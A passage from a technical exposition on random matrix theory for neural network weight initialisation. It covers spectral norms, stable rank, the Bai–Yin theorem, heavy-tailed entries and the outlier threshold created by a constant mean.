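For large n, both the shortfall and the standard deviation are close to 0.8·n^(−2/3). The spectral norm of A has a smaller standard deviation than its Frobenius norm (0.008 against 0.022), but a larger one as a percentage of the norm (0.4% against 0.07%).

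These figures rest on a limit theorem, so their accuracy depends on the size of the matrix. Johnstone simulated 10,000 matrices at each of several sizes. The fraction of simulated values below the Tracy–Widom law's 95% point was 94.8% for 5×5 matrices, 95.4% for 10×10 and 95.0% for 100×100. The lower tail converges more slowly, with 0.3%, 1.5% and 4.2% of values below the 5% point at the same sizes. Matrices with a 4:1 aspect ratio, like B and C, behaved similarly, and at 100×400 the fraction below the 5% point was 4.9%. The approximation is therefore good enough for any layer with a hundred or more inputs and outputs, and in the upper tail for much smaller ones.

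The norm of a very small matrix can be well below the bulk edge. Johnstone lists the eigenvalues for one random 10×10 example, and the largest is 3.07 after division by 10. The norm of that matrix was therefore √30.7 = 5.5, 12% below the estimate √10 + √10 = 6.3. With the correction, the predicted mean is about 5.6, so this draw was ordinary.

Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy–Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, proves that with carefully chosen centring and scaling, the error in the approximate probabilities is of order p^(−2/3), where p is the smaller dimension. For A, this is about 0.01 times a constant.

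An error of 0.01 in a probability matters little near the middle of the distribution but could make an estimate of one in a million meaningless. The Davidson–Szarek bound and the Tracy–Widom law are therefore useful for different purposes. Suppose that a matrix with A's shape and scale has a norm of 2.05. The Davidson–Szarek bound gives this a probability of at most 28%, which is no reason to suspect the matrix. The Tracy–Widom law gives a probability far below one in a million. The exact figure is unreliable so far out in the tail, but the norm is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, so the matrix is very unlikely to be an ordinary draw. Of the two, only the Davidson–Szarek bound provides a ceiling that holds with a proven probability.

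### The stable rank of a Gaussian matrix

With both norms known, the stable rank follows. The Frobenius norm is close to σ√(mn) and the spectral norm to σ(√m+√n), so

‖W‖_F²/‖W‖² ≈ mn/(√m+√n)².

The scale σ cancels, so LeCun's, He's and Glorot's rules all give the same stable rank. So does transposing the matrix, which is why B and C agree:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 32 | 64 | 32 |
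| Spectral norm, limiting value | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Spectral norm, corrected for size | 1.992 | 2.993 | 1.496 |
| Stable rank, limiting value | 256 | 455 | 455 |
| Number of non-zero singular values | 1024 | 1024 | 1024 |

Using the corrected spectral norms raises the stable ranks slightly, to 258 for A and 457 for B and C.

For an n×n matrix, the formula gives a stable rank of n/4. The Marchenko–Pastur law explains the factor of four. The stable rank is the number of singular values multiplied by the ratio of their mean square to their largest square. For A, the mean square is 1 and the largest square is 4. The singular values of B lie between 1 and 3, a narrower relative spread, so its stable rank is 44% of the maximum instead of 25%. If one dimension stays fixed and the other grows, the relative spread shrinks and the stable rank approaches the smaller dimension. A Gaussian matrix whose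 smaller dimension is p therefore has a stable rank between about p/4 and p.

The stable rank of an n×n Gaussian matrix G is the squared ratio of its Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is close to n and the spectral norm is close to 2√n, so the stable rank is close to n/4. Sources that list it as n are giving its order of growth, which is enough for many theoretical purposes where constant factors do not matter. Someone who measures 256 for a 1024×1024 matrix and expects 1024 might conclude that the matrix has lost three quarters of its directions, but 256 is what independent Gaussian entries should give.

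## What the Bai-Yin theorem guarantees and what it does not

The comparison argument that gave σ(√m + √n) works only for Gaussian entries. The Bai–Yin theorem gives the same limit for almost any mean-zero distribution, including the uniform and truncated Gaussian distributions that many initialisers use.

To state it, take an infinite table of independent, identically distributed random numbers with mean zero and finite variance σ², and let W be the top-left corner with m rows and n columns. Let both dimensions grow so that m/n approaches a positive constant y. Then

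‖W‖/√n → σ(1 + √y) almost surely

if and only if the fourth moment E[W_ij⁴] is finite. If it is infinite, the limit superior of ‖W‖/√n is infinite with probability one, which means that the ratio exceeds any given number at infinitely many sizes. Silverstein (1994), in *The spectral radii and norms of large dimensional non-central random matrices*, gives the theorem in this two-sided form.

In the theorem, the variance of the entries stays fixed as the matrix grows. LeCun initialisation also divides the matrix by √n, so the spectral norm itself tends to 1 + √y.

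For Gaussian weights the theorem adds little, since the Davidson–Szarek bound and the Marchenko–Pastur law already give the limit.

### Who proved which part

Geman (1980) proved the first almost sure limit in *A Limit Theorem for the Norm of Random Matrices*. He assumed that all moments exist and satisfy E|W_ij|^k ≤ k^(ck) for some constant c and every k ≥ 2. Gaussian and bounded entries both satisfy this, so his result already covers the usual initialisers.

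Yin, Krishnaiah and Bai (1988), in *On the limit of the largest eigenvalue*, reduced the requirement to a finite fourth moment. Bai, Silverstein and Yin (1988), in *A Note on the Largest Eigenvalue*, proved that this condition is also necessary.

The theorem is named after Bai and Yin (1993), who mainly studied the smallest singular value in *Limit of the Smallest Eigenvalue of a Large Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrix*. Their method also gives the largest, but they call that a known result and credit it to earlier work by Yin and colleagues. Some writers, such as Tikhomirov (2014) in *The limit of the smallest singular value of random matrices*, therefore use the name only for the smallest singular value.

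Most of these papers state their limits for the eigenvalues of WWᵀ/n, which are the squared singular values of W/√n. For a square matrix with σ = 1, the limit for the largest eigenvalue is 4, so the largest singular value of W/√n tends to the square root, 2.

### The moment method

The Marchenko–Pastur law needs only a finite variance, so the main task of the proof is to rule out a norm clearly above the bulk edge. The moment method does this using the trace of (WᵀW)^k, the sum of its diagonal entries. This trace equals the sum of the 2k-th powers of the singular values of W, so it is at least ‖W‖^(2k), and the largest singular value dominates the sum as k increases.

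The trace also expands into products of 2k entries of W, whose averages we can compute. For k = 2 it is the sum of W_ij·W_il·W_kj·W_kl over all rows i, k and all columns j, l. If the two rows differ and the two columns differ, the four entries are independent and the product averages to zero. What remains is

- mn(m + n − 2) products of two different squared entries, each with average σ⁴;
- mn fourth powers, each with average E[W_ij⁴].

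For a matrix with the shape and variance of A, the total is 2049 if the entries are Gaussian, 2047.8 if they are uniform, and 2047 if they are all ±σ. The distribution affects only the terms that are fourth powers of entries, and there are too few of these to change the total much.

The same thing happens for larger k. A product averages to zero if any entry appears in it exactly once, and in most of the remaining products every entry appears exactly twice. Those contribute σ^(2k) each, whatever the distribution. For an n×n matrix with σ² = 1/n, counting them gives an expected trace of about n·(2k)!/(k!(k+1)!). The 2k-th root of the expected trace is an upper bound on the average norm. For A it comes to:

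| k | Bound on the average norm of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.09 |

With k = 1 the trace is the squared Frobenius norm. For fixed n, the bound falls towards 2 as k grows, since (2k)!/(k!(k+1)!) grows roughly like 4^k. But the factor n contributes n^(1/(2k)) to the bound, which for any fixed k grows without limit as n increases. So k has to grow faster than log n for the bound to approach 2 as n increases.

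But when k is large, some products contain a high power of a single entry, and the average of that power may be infinite even when the fourth moment is finite. Bai (1999), in *Methodologies in spectral analysis of large dimensional random matrices, a review*, sets out how truncation solves this problem for symmetric matrices. He replaces every entry larger than δ√n in absolute value with zero, where δ shrinks slowly to zero as n grows. If the fourth moment is finite, then with probability one this changes the matrix for only finitely many n, so the limit stays the same. Truncation can give the entries a small nonzero mean, so he subtracts that too, and the effect of the subtraction vanishes in the limit. The remaining entries are small enough for the counting argument to work with k growing faster than log n.

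### Why the fourth moment decides

The spectral norm is at least the absolute value of every entry, so the theorem can hold only if the largest absolute value stays below a constant times √n.

An n×n matrix has n² entries, and the expected number that exceed K√n in absolute value is n²·P(|W_ij| > K√n). If the entries have a finite fourth moment, this tends to zero for every K > 0. The condition involves the fourth power because the norm grows like √n, and (√n)⁴ equals the number of entries, n².

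Bai and colleagues used this to prove, in barely two pages, that a finite fourth moment is necessary. They split the columns of the infinite table into blocks, where block k contains columns 2^(k−1) to 2^k − 1, and keep only as many rows as the matrix has at that size. The number of entries in block k is therefore proportional to 4^k. If the fourth moment is infinite, the probabilities that block k contains an entry above K·2^(k/2) sum to infinity. The blocks are independent, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma infinitely many of them contain such an entry. This holds for every K, so ‖W‖/√n has no finite upper limit.

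### The same limit for different initialisers

Only the variance of the entries enters the limit, so uniform, truncated Gaussian and ±σ initialisers with the same variance have the same predicted norm. The prediction must use the entries' actual variance.

By default, PyTorch's linear layer draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their variance is 1/(3n), so the limit of the spectral norm is (1 + √(m/n))/√3, or 1.155 for a square layer. Anyone who mistakes 1/√n for the standard deviation will expect 2 for a square layer and may suspect a bug.

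Truncated Gaussians cause a smaller error of the same sort. Redrawing every value more than two standard deviations from the mean lowers the standard deviation by 12%, and only some software corrects for this.

| Distribution of the weights | Standard deviation × √n | Shape of A | Shape of B | Shape of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, LeCun's rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Uniform between ±√3/√n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
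| Gaussian cut off at two standard deviations, uncorrected | 0.880 | 1.76 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Uniform between ±1/√n (PyTorch default) | 0.577 | 1.155 | 1.732 | 0.866 |

The finite-size correction applies to these distributions too. *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality* (Ding and Yang, 2016) proves that the fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue follow the Tracy–Widom law for a wide class of distributions that includes all of them. A 1024×1024 layer with PyTorch's default initialisation should therefore have a spectral norm of about 1.150 ± 0.005.

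### The smallest singular value

Bai and Yin showed in 1993 that, for a matrix with more rows than columns, the smallest singular value divided by √m tends almost surely to σ(1 − √(n/m)). For the shape and variance of B this gives 1, which matches the lower end of the Gaussian bulk.

Bai and Yin assumed a finite fourth moment here too, but Tikhomirov showed that a finite variance is enough. We can expect this because deleting rows of W can only reduce the length of Wx, so the smallest singular value of W is at least as large as it would be without the rows that contain huge entries. With finite variance, only a vanishing fraction of rows contain an entry above any fixed multiple of √n, and deleting so few rows should hardly change the smallest singular value. Huge entries cannot make it small, although they can make the largest singular value huge. Tikhomirov's proof instead truncates the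 entries at a fixed level and then applies Bai and Yin's theorem to the truncated matrix.

For a square matrix the limit is zero, so the theorem does not determine how small the smallest singular value is. Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, show that for standardised entries it is of order 1/√n, and that its distribution at this scale is the same as for Gaussian entries, provided enough moments are finite. Edelman had already computed the Gaussian case, and by his formula half of all draws of A have a smallest singular value below about 0.0005. A is almost certainly invertible, but its inverse typically stretches some vector by a factor of a thousand or more.

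### Where the theorem stops

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, which can be extremely slow for some distributions. Suppose each entry is 1000 or −1000 with a total probability of one in a million, and zero otherwise. The variance is 1 and the fourth moment is a million, so the theorem applies. But such a 1000×1000 matrix has one non-zero entry on average. Its spectral norm is 0 in about 37% of draws and at least 1000 in the rest, while the theorem's estimate, √m + √n, is about 63. The estimate becomes good only when every row contains many non-zero entries, which requires far more than a million columns.

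The aspect ratio must also approach a positive constant. If m/n tends to zero instead, nearly all the singular values of W/√n converge to σ. Bai describes their spread on a finer scale when both dimensions still grow. The eigenvalues of √(n/m)·(WWᵀ/n − σ²I), where I is the identity matrix, fill the interval from −2σ² to 2σ² in a semicircular distribution. For a 100×1,000,000 matrix with σ = 1, this puts the bulk of the singular values of W/√n between about 0.99 and 1.01. The formula 1 ± √(m/n) gives the same range, but the semicircle law describes only the bulk, so it does not rule out a stray singular value outside that range.

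The law of large numbers separately shows that ‖W‖_F/√(mn) tends to σ whenever the variance is finite. If the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite, then of the two norms, only the Frobenius norm is predictable to leading order.

The theorem also does not cover the singular vectors, which depend on more than the variance of the entries. For Gaussian entries, the singular vectors point in uniformly random directions. They cannot behave in quite the same way for entries of ±σ, because every row of W then has length exactly σ√n, whereas the row lengths of a Gaussian matrix vary. Bai reviews results by Silverstein showing that, for entries with mean 0 and variance 1, certain statistics of the singular vectors have the Gaussian limit in every direction only if the fourth moment is 3, as it is for Gaussian entries. The fourth moment is 1.8 for uniform entries and 1 for entries of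 ±1.

The theorem requires the entries to be independent. Sorting the entries of A, as described earlier, makes them dependent and raises the spectral norm from 2 to almost 32. Dependence can also lower the norm. Each entry of a random 1024×1024 orthogonal matrix has nearly the same distribution as an entry of A, but the matrix's spectral norm is exactly 1.

The Bai-Yin limits may still hold when the entries are weakly dependent, but this needs a new proof. For example, a sample correlation matrix is computed from a data matrix after centring each row and scaling the rows to a common length, which makes the entries within each row dependent. *Almost sure limit of the smallest eigenvalue of the sample correlation matrix* reports that Jiang proved the usual limit for the largest eigenvalue in 2004, more than ten years after Bai and Yin's paper, but at the time could only conjecture the limit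 for the smallest.

The entries must also share one distribution. Setting half of A's rows to zero and multiplying the other half by √2 leaves the average variance unchanged, but the nonzero rows now form a 512×1024 matrix with a larger σ, and the norm is about 2.41.

Finally, the mean must be zero. Silverstein's example is a 100×100 matrix of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.289, so 2σ√n is about 5.8, but the spectral norm is close to 50. The theorem still applies if we subtract 0.5 from every entry, so it is a useful step when the mean is not zero.

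### Singular values are not eigenvalues

The largest absolute value of a square matrix's eigenvalues is its spectral radius, which is easily confused with the spectral norm. For a large n×n matrix with independent entries of mean zero, the spectral norm is about 2σ√n and the spectral radius is about σ√n. When σ = 1/√n, software that returns the eigenvalues will show a largest absolute value of about 1, even though the spectral norm is about 2.

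The spectral radius never exceeds the norm, and the two are equal for normal matrices (those that satisfy WWᵀ = WᵀW), which include symmetric matrices. *Spectral radius of random matrices with independent entries* (2019) interprets the gap between them as a sign that a random matrix with independent entries is far from normal. The 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) also has such a gap, since its eigenvalues are complex numbers of absolute value 2 and its norm is 2.83.

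Geman (1986), in *The Spectral Radius of Large Random Matrices*, proved that the spectral radius divided by √n is at most σ in the limit, and computer experiments suggested to him that it converges to σ. Bai gives a short derivation of the upper bound under a finite fourth moment. It starts from a result by Bai and Yin on powers of a random matrix:

limsup ‖(W/√n)^k‖ ≤ (k + 1)·σ^k almost surely, for every k.

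For k = 1 the right side is the familiar 2σ. The kth power of the spectral radius is at most the norm of the kth power of the matrix, so in the limit the spectral radius of W/√n is at most (k + 1)^(1/k)·σ, which tends to σ as k grows. Applying A ten times lengthens a vector by a factor of at most about 11, rather than 2^10 = 1024, because A does not map the direction it stretches most to itself.

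Heavy tails widen the gap between the spectral norm and the spectral radius. *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix* (Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada, 2020) proves that the spectral radius divided by √n converges to σ in probability whenever the variance is finite, with no condition on the fourth moment. An extreme case suggests why. If a matrix's only non-zero entry is 1000 and lies off the diagonal, its spectral norm is 1000 but all its eigenvalues are zero.

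Unequal variances also affect the norm and the spectral radius differently. In the version of A with half its rows set to zero, the norm rises to 2.41 but the spectral radius stays near 1. More generally, *Spectral radius of random matrices with independent entries* builds on an earlier result that the spectral radius is close to the square root of the spectral radius of the table of variances. *On the spectral radius and the characteristic polynomial of a random matrix* (2025) gives an upper bound on the spectral radius under assumptions that also allow sparse tables, where most variances are zero.

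### Heavy-tailed entries

Suppose the entries have power-law tails, P(|W_ij| > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1, with random signs so that the mean is zero. The fourth moment is finite when α > 4 and infinite otherwise.

Ben Arous, Péché and Auffinger (2007) prove in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* that, for α below 4, the ratio of ‖W‖ to the largest entry in absolute value tends to 1 in probability. The same holds for the second singular value and the second-largest entry, and so on. The norm therefore grows like (mn)^(1/α), or n^(2/α) for a square matrix, which is faster than √n. It also stays unpredictable however large the matrix is, because the probability that ‖W‖ is at most x·(mn)^(1/α) tends to exp(−x^(−α)). For α = 3, about one large matrix in ten has a norm more than 2.1 times (mn)^(1/3).

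The probability that the largest entry exceeds the bulk edge can rise slowly with matrix size. With α = 3, the entries have standard deviation √3, and the bulk edge of a 1024×1024 matrix is at 111. The largest entry exceeds that in about 54% of draws. For a 16,384×16,384 matrix, the bulk edge is at 443, and the largest entry exceeds it in about 95% of draws.

At exactly α = 4, the largest entry and the bulk edge both grow like √n, so neither dominates as n grows. The standard deviation is √2, and in a large square matrix the largest entry exceeds the bulk edge with a probability of about 1.6%. The norm is usually close to the bulk edge, but the small fraction of draws where it is not does not vanish as the matrix grows.

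Tails only slightly lighter than this are enough for convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of a norm far from the limit tends to zero as the matrix grows. Silverstein (1989), in *On the Weak Limit of the Largest Eigenvalue*, proved that the norm converges in this sense exactly when the mean is zero and x⁴·P(|W_ij| > x) tends to zero as x grows. Ding and Yang proved that the same tail condition is necessary and sufficient for Tracy–Widom fluctuations.

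Some distributions satisfy the condition but have an infinite fourth moment. Ding and Yang give an example with P(W_ij > x) = e⁴/(x⁴·ln x) for x > e, which we can centre by subtracting the mean. ‖W‖/√n then converges in probability, so a single very large matrix will most likely have a norm near the bulk edge, but it does not converge almost surely. The chance that an n×n matrix has an entry above K√n is roughly proportional to 1/ln n, which tends to zero. But if one matrix keeps doubling in size, the chances at successive doublings fall off only like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These add up to infinity, and ‖W‖/√n will exceed any given number again and again as the matrix grows.

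## Adding a constant mean

With a non-zero μ, the matrix W = σG + μ11ᵀ is the sum of a random part, whose norm is close to σ(√m + √n), and a constant part, whose only non-zero singular value is the mean strength θ = |μ|√(mn). By the triangle inequality, the norm of a sum differs from the norm of one term by at most the norm of the other, so

|‖W‖ − θ| ≤ ‖σG‖ ≈ σ(√m + √n).

Silverstein starts from this bound in his 1994 paper on matrices with a mean. It works well when the mean is large. For A with μ = σ, θ is 32 and the norm must lie between 30 and 34. With μ = σ/10, θ is 3.2 and the range is 1.2 to 5.2, which is too wide to be useful. With μ = σ/100, θ is 0.32 and the norm lies between 1.68 and 2.32, so the bound doesn't determine whether the mean raises the norm at all.

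Test vectors give a better lower bound. Let u be the unit vector with m equal entries and v the unit vector with n equal entries, so that the constant part is θuvᵀ. (If μ is negative, we reverse the sign of u.) Then Wv is θu plus σ times a vector of m independent standard normals, so its squared length is close to θ² + σ²m. Similarly, the squared length of Wᵀu is close to θ² + σ²n. The norm of W is at least the larger of these two lengths. For A with μ = σ/10 this bound is about 3.35, so the noise adds to the effect of the mean even along the all-ones direction. The true norm is higher because the unit vector that W stretches most is not exactly v.

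### The outlier threshold

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*, found the exact limit. In the notation used here, for large m and n,

- ‖W‖ ≈ σ(√m + √n) if θ ≤ σ(mn)^(1/4);
- ‖W‖ ≈ √((θ² + σ²m)(θ² + σ²n)) / θ if θ > σ(mn)^(1/4).

Below the threshold, the constant part has no effect on the norm to leading order. Above it, the largest singular value separates from the bulk. Squaring the second formula gives θ² + σ²(m + n) + σ⁴mn/θ², which is often easier to compute. The two formulas agree at the threshold.

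Their paper states the result for a matrix with at least as many columns as rows and noise of variance 1 over the number of columns. The threshold is then c^(1/4), where c is the number of rows divided by the number of columns. To convert, we multiply both θ and the norm by σ times the square root of the larger dimension. The limit applies when θ stays a fixed multiple of σ√n as the matrix grows, so μ/σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

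A constant mean can produce only one outlier singular value. It adds a matrix of rank one to σG, which moves each singular value past at most one of its neighbours, so the second singular value of W cannot exceed the first singular value of σG. The second singular value therefore stays at the bulk edge however large the mean is.

For a square matrix with σ²n = 1, such as A, the threshold is θ = 1, and above this threshold the spectral norm is θ + 1/θ. The table also gives the squared overlap, which is the squared dot product of the leading right singular vector with v.

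| μ | θ | Range from the triangle inequality | Limiting ‖W‖ | Squared overlap | Increase in ‖W‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ/100 | 0.32 | 1.68 to 2.32 | 2 | 0 | 0.005% |
| σ/32 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.05% |
| σ/20 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.225 | 0.61 | 0.12% |
| σ/10 | 3.2 | 1.2 to 5.2 | 3.51 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| σ | 32 | 30 to 34 | 32.03 | 0.999 | 41% |

A reaches the threshold at μ = σ/32, where the Frobenius norm has risen by only 0.05%. At μ = σ/10, the spectral norm is 76% above its zero-mean value, but the Frobenius norm has risen by less than 0.5%. The stable rank therefore falls from 256 at μ = 0 to 84 at μ = σ/10 and 2 at μ = σ.

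B and C have four times as many entries as A, so their threshold is lower, at μ = σ/45. With μ = σ/10, the norm of B rises from 3 to 6.79 and that of C from 1.5 to 3.39. The formula is symmetric in m and n, so the norms of B and C differ only by the factor of two in σ.

In terms of μ, the threshold is |μ|/σ = (mn)^(−1/4), or 1/√n for a square matrix. Any fixed ratio μ/σ, however small, crosses it once the matrix is wide enough. A mean of σ/100 does so at a width of 10,000. For square matrices under LeCun's rule, the limiting norms are:

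| Width | μ = 0 | μ = σ/100 | μ = σ/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 2 | 2.23 |
| 1024 | 2 | 2 | 3.51 |
| 4096 | 2 | 2 | 6.56 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 2.06 | 12.88 |
| 65,536 | 2 | 2.95 | 25.64 |

A mean that has no effect in a small test model may therefore dominate the spectral norm in a larger one with the same ratio μ/σ. If the constant is fixed instead of the ratio, the norm grows even faster with width, because LeCun's rule also reduces σ as the width increases. Adding 0.001 to every weight of a square layer gives θ = 1.02 at a width of 1024 and 4.1 at 4096.

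### Where the threshold comes from

The square case with σ²n = 1 has a short derivation. Write N for the random part σG, and suppose that W has a singular value z larger than every singular value of N. Let a and b be its unit singular vectors, so that Wb = za and Wᵀa = zb. Since W = N + θuvᵀ,

za = Nb + θ(v·b)u and zb = Nᵀa + θ(u·a)v.

We multiply the first equation by z, substitute the second, and solve for a:

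a = θ(v·b)·z(z²I − NNᵀ)⁻¹u + θ(u·a)·(z²I − NNᵀ)⁻¹Nv.

Now take the dot product of both sides with u. The first term on the right contains uᵀz(z²I − NNᵀ)⁻¹u, which is a weighted average of z/(z² − s²) over the singular values s of N. The weights are the squared components of u along the left singular vectors of N. For Gaussian noise these vectors point in uniformly random directions, so no part of the spectrum gets more than its share of the weight, and the weighted average is close to the plain average, which we call g(z). The second term contains uᵀ(z²I − NNᵀ)⁻¹Nv. It is close to zero, because the components of u and v along the singular vectors of N have unrelated signs. What remains is

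u·a = θ·g(z)·(v·b).

The same steps starting from b give v·b = θ·g(z)·(u·a). Multiplying the two equations and cancelling the overlaps leaves θ²g(z)² = 1, so the outlier solves

g(z) = 1/θ.

To find g, expand z/(z² − s²) as 1/z + s²/z³ + s⁴/z⁵ + … and average each term. The average of s^(2k) is (2k)!/(k!(k+1)!), the same number that appeared in the moment method. Therefore

g(z) = 1/z + 1/z³ + 2/z⁵ + 5/z⁷ + 14/z⁹ + …

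The coefficients are the Catalan numbers. Each one is a sum of products of earlier ones, for example 5 = 1·2 + 1·1 + 2·1, and this rule is equivalent to the equation zg = 1 + g², or

g + 1/g = z.

Substituting g = 1/θ gives z = θ + 1/θ.

This step also explains the threshold at θ = 1. As z increases from the bulk edge at 2, g(z) falls steadily from 1 towards 0, so the equation g(z) = 1/θ has exactly one solution when θ is above 1. If θ is below 1, then 1/θ exceeds every value g takes above the edge, and no singular value can separate from the bulk.

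For a rectangular matrix, the averages for the two sides differ because the longer side has extra zero singular values. The condition becomes that the product of the two averages equals 1/θ², and solving this gives the general formula. *The Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors of Finite, Low Rank Perturbations*, an earlier paper by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), gives the corresponding equation for the eigenvalues λ of a symmetric matrix, where g(z) is the average of 1/(z − λ).

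The threshold depends on how the singular values of the noise thin out near the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi state that it is positive when their density falls to zero there, as it does for Gaussian noise. A random orthogonal matrix is the opposite case, with every singular value equal to 1. Its average is g(z) = z/(z² − 1), which grows without limit as z approaches 1, so g(z) = 1/θ has a solution for every positive θ:

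‖W‖ ≈ (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2.

Adding a constant mean of strength 0.32 leaves the spectral norm of the Gaussian matrix A at 2, but raises that of a 1024×1024 orthogonal matrix from 1 to 1.17.

The sudden appearance of an outlier is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who described it in 2005 for sample covariance matrices.

### The direction of the top singular vectors

An outlier also changes which input the matrix stretches most. The top singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix point in random directions when there is no mean, but above the threshold they partly align with the all-ones directions u and v.

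The amount follows from the formula for the norm. If θ increases by a small amount δ, then W changes by δuvᵀ, and its largest singular value changes by δ(u·a)(v·b) to first order. The slope of ‖W‖ as a function of θ is therefore the product of the two overlaps. For a square matrix with σ²n = 1, the slope of θ + 1/θ is 1 − 1/θ². The two overlaps are equal in size, as u·a = θ·g(z)·(v·b) shows when g(z) = 1/θ, so

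(u·a)² = (v·b)² = 1 − 1/θ².

For A with μ = σ/10, the squared overlap is 0.90, so the top singular vectors are about 18 degrees from the all-ones directions. The norm has zero slope in θ at the threshold, so it rises slowly above the bulk edge, to 2.009 at θ = 1.1 and 2.17 at θ = 1.5. The squared overlap rises much faster, to 0.17 at θ = 1.1 and 0.56 at θ = 1.5.

For other shapes, the squared overlaps are

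- (1 − σ⁴mn/θ⁴) / (1 + σ²m/θ²) on the output side, between a and u;
- (1 − σ⁴mn/θ⁴) / (1 + σ²n/θ²) on the input side, between b and v.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove these limits, and Shmalo writes them in essentially this form in *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (2026). The overlap is smaller on the longer side because the noise has more dimensions in which to perturb the singular vector. With μ = σ/10, the squared overlap for B is 0.91 on the output side, which has 4096 dimensions, and 0.97 on the input side, which has 1024. For C the two values are swapped.

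Below the threshold, both overlaps tend to zero. A mean of σ/100 in A therefore has no visible effect on the largest singular value or its singular vectors.

### Near the threshold and above it

The formulas describe a limit, and in a finite matrix the transition is gradual. Ding (2017), in *High dimensional deformed rectangular matrices with applications in matrix denoising*, shows that when σ²n = 1, the transition takes place over a range of θ whose width is proportional to n^(−1/3). For n = 1024 this is about 0.1, so the threshold of A is better treated as a range of θ from roughly 0.9 to 1.1, or of μ from σ/36 to σ/29. Below this range, the norm stays within order n^(−2/3) of the bulk edge, which is the scale of the Tracy–Widom fluctuations, up to a slightly larger power of n. The squared overlaps are of order 1/n, about the same as for two unrelated directions.

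At θ = 1.1, the limiting norm of 2.009 is only two standard deviations above the zero-mean value of 1.992 ± 0.008, so the norm of a single matrix would not be enough to tell whether that matrix has an outlier. At θ = 1.5, the norm is more than twenty standard deviations above the zero-mean value.

Clearly above the threshold, the norm has a Gaussian distribution instead of a Tracy–Widom one. For a square Gaussian matrix with σ²n = 1, its standard deviation is approximately

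σ√(1 − 1/θ²).

For A with μ = σ/10, this gives a norm of 3.51 ± 0.03. The standard deviation of the norm approaches σ when the mean is large and shrinks as the mean decreases towards the threshold, where Tracy–Widom fluctuations dominate.

This formula comes from the central limit argument of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, with an error corrected. In the preprint dated January 2012, one lemma contains a function where its proof gives the function's derivative. The variance in the theorem that follows tends to zero for large θ, which contradicts Silverstein's result below, so the printed variance is unreliable.

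The overlaps fluctuate too. *Singular vector and singular subspace distribution for the matrix denoising model* (Bao, Ding and Wang, 2018) gives their limiting distribution above the threshold, which is Gaussian when the noise is Gaussian. For A with μ = σ/10, the paper's formula gives a squared overlap of 0.902 ± 0.004. The variance in the formula grows without limit close to the threshold, so the direction of the top singular vector becomes unpredictable before the outlier disappears.

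### A fixed mean in a growing matrix

In Silverstein's paper, μ and σ stay fixed while the matrix grows, so θ is eventually far above the threshold. For μ > 0 and entries with a finite fourth moment, he proves that

‖W‖ = θ + (σ²/(2μ))·(√(m/n) + √(n/m)) + X + Z/√n.

Here X, the sum of all the entries of σG divided by √(mn), has mean zero and variance σ², and Z is random and bounded in probability. The second term is a fixed upward shift, equal to σ²/μ for a square matrix. If μ is negative, the same result holds with |μ| in place of μ and the sign of X reversed.

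The theorem shows that the difference between the norm and θ stays bounded, whereas the triangle inequality gives only a bound of order √n. Adding the random term X to θ gives exactly √(mn) times the average entry of W. When the mean is large, nearly all the variation in the norm from draw to draw comes from the average entry. For A with μ = σ, the norm has a standard deviation of 0.03, and knowing the average entry would reduce this to about 0.001.

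For the 100×100 uniform matrix in Silverstein's example, μ = 1/2 and σ² = 1/12, so θ = 50 and the shift is 1/6. The predicted norm is 50.17, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The triangle inequality bounds the norm between 44.2 and 55.8.

The largest eigenvalue of a square matrix has a similar expansion but no shift:

λ = μn + X + Z′/√n,

where Z′ is another quantity that stays bounded in probability. In 1000 simulated matrices of this kind, Silverstein found largest eigenvalues between 49.06 and 51.13. Because the same X appears in both expansions, the norm and the largest eigenvalue of a given matrix rise and fall together, with the norm about 1/6 higher.

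The difference comes from the second-order terms in the noise N. Expanding the equation for the eigenvalue produces the term uᵀN²u, whose average is only σ² because the product N·N rarely multiplies an entry of N by itself. Expanding the equation for the norm instead produces ‖Nᵀu‖² and ‖Nv‖², which are sums of squares with averages σ²n and σ²m. The shift is their total divided by 2θ. For a symmetric matrix, N² equals NNᵀ, so the largest eigenvalue has the shift too.

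For A with μ = σ/10, the spectral norm is about 3.51 and the largest eigenvalue is about 3.2. Each has a standard deviation of about σ, and the gap between them is ten times σ.

Silverstein's expansion and the exact limit apply to different regimes, but they agree where both are valid. When θ is large, the exact formula becomes

√((θ² + σ²m)(θ² + σ²n)) / θ ≈ θ + σ²(m + n)/(2θ),

and substituting θ = |μ|√(mn) in the last term gives Silverstein's shift. The next correction is −σ⁴(m − n)²/(8θ³). For B with μ = σ/10, it accounts for the small difference between 6.791 from the expansion and 6.787 from the exact limit. For a square matrix the correction is zero, and in fact the two formulas are identical: θ + σ²/|μ| and θ + σ²n/θ are the same number. Silverstein's formula therefore remains accurate for square matrices almost down to the threshold. Below it the formula fails badly. For A with μ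 = σ/100 it gives 3.4, while the true norm is about 2.

### Means with more structure

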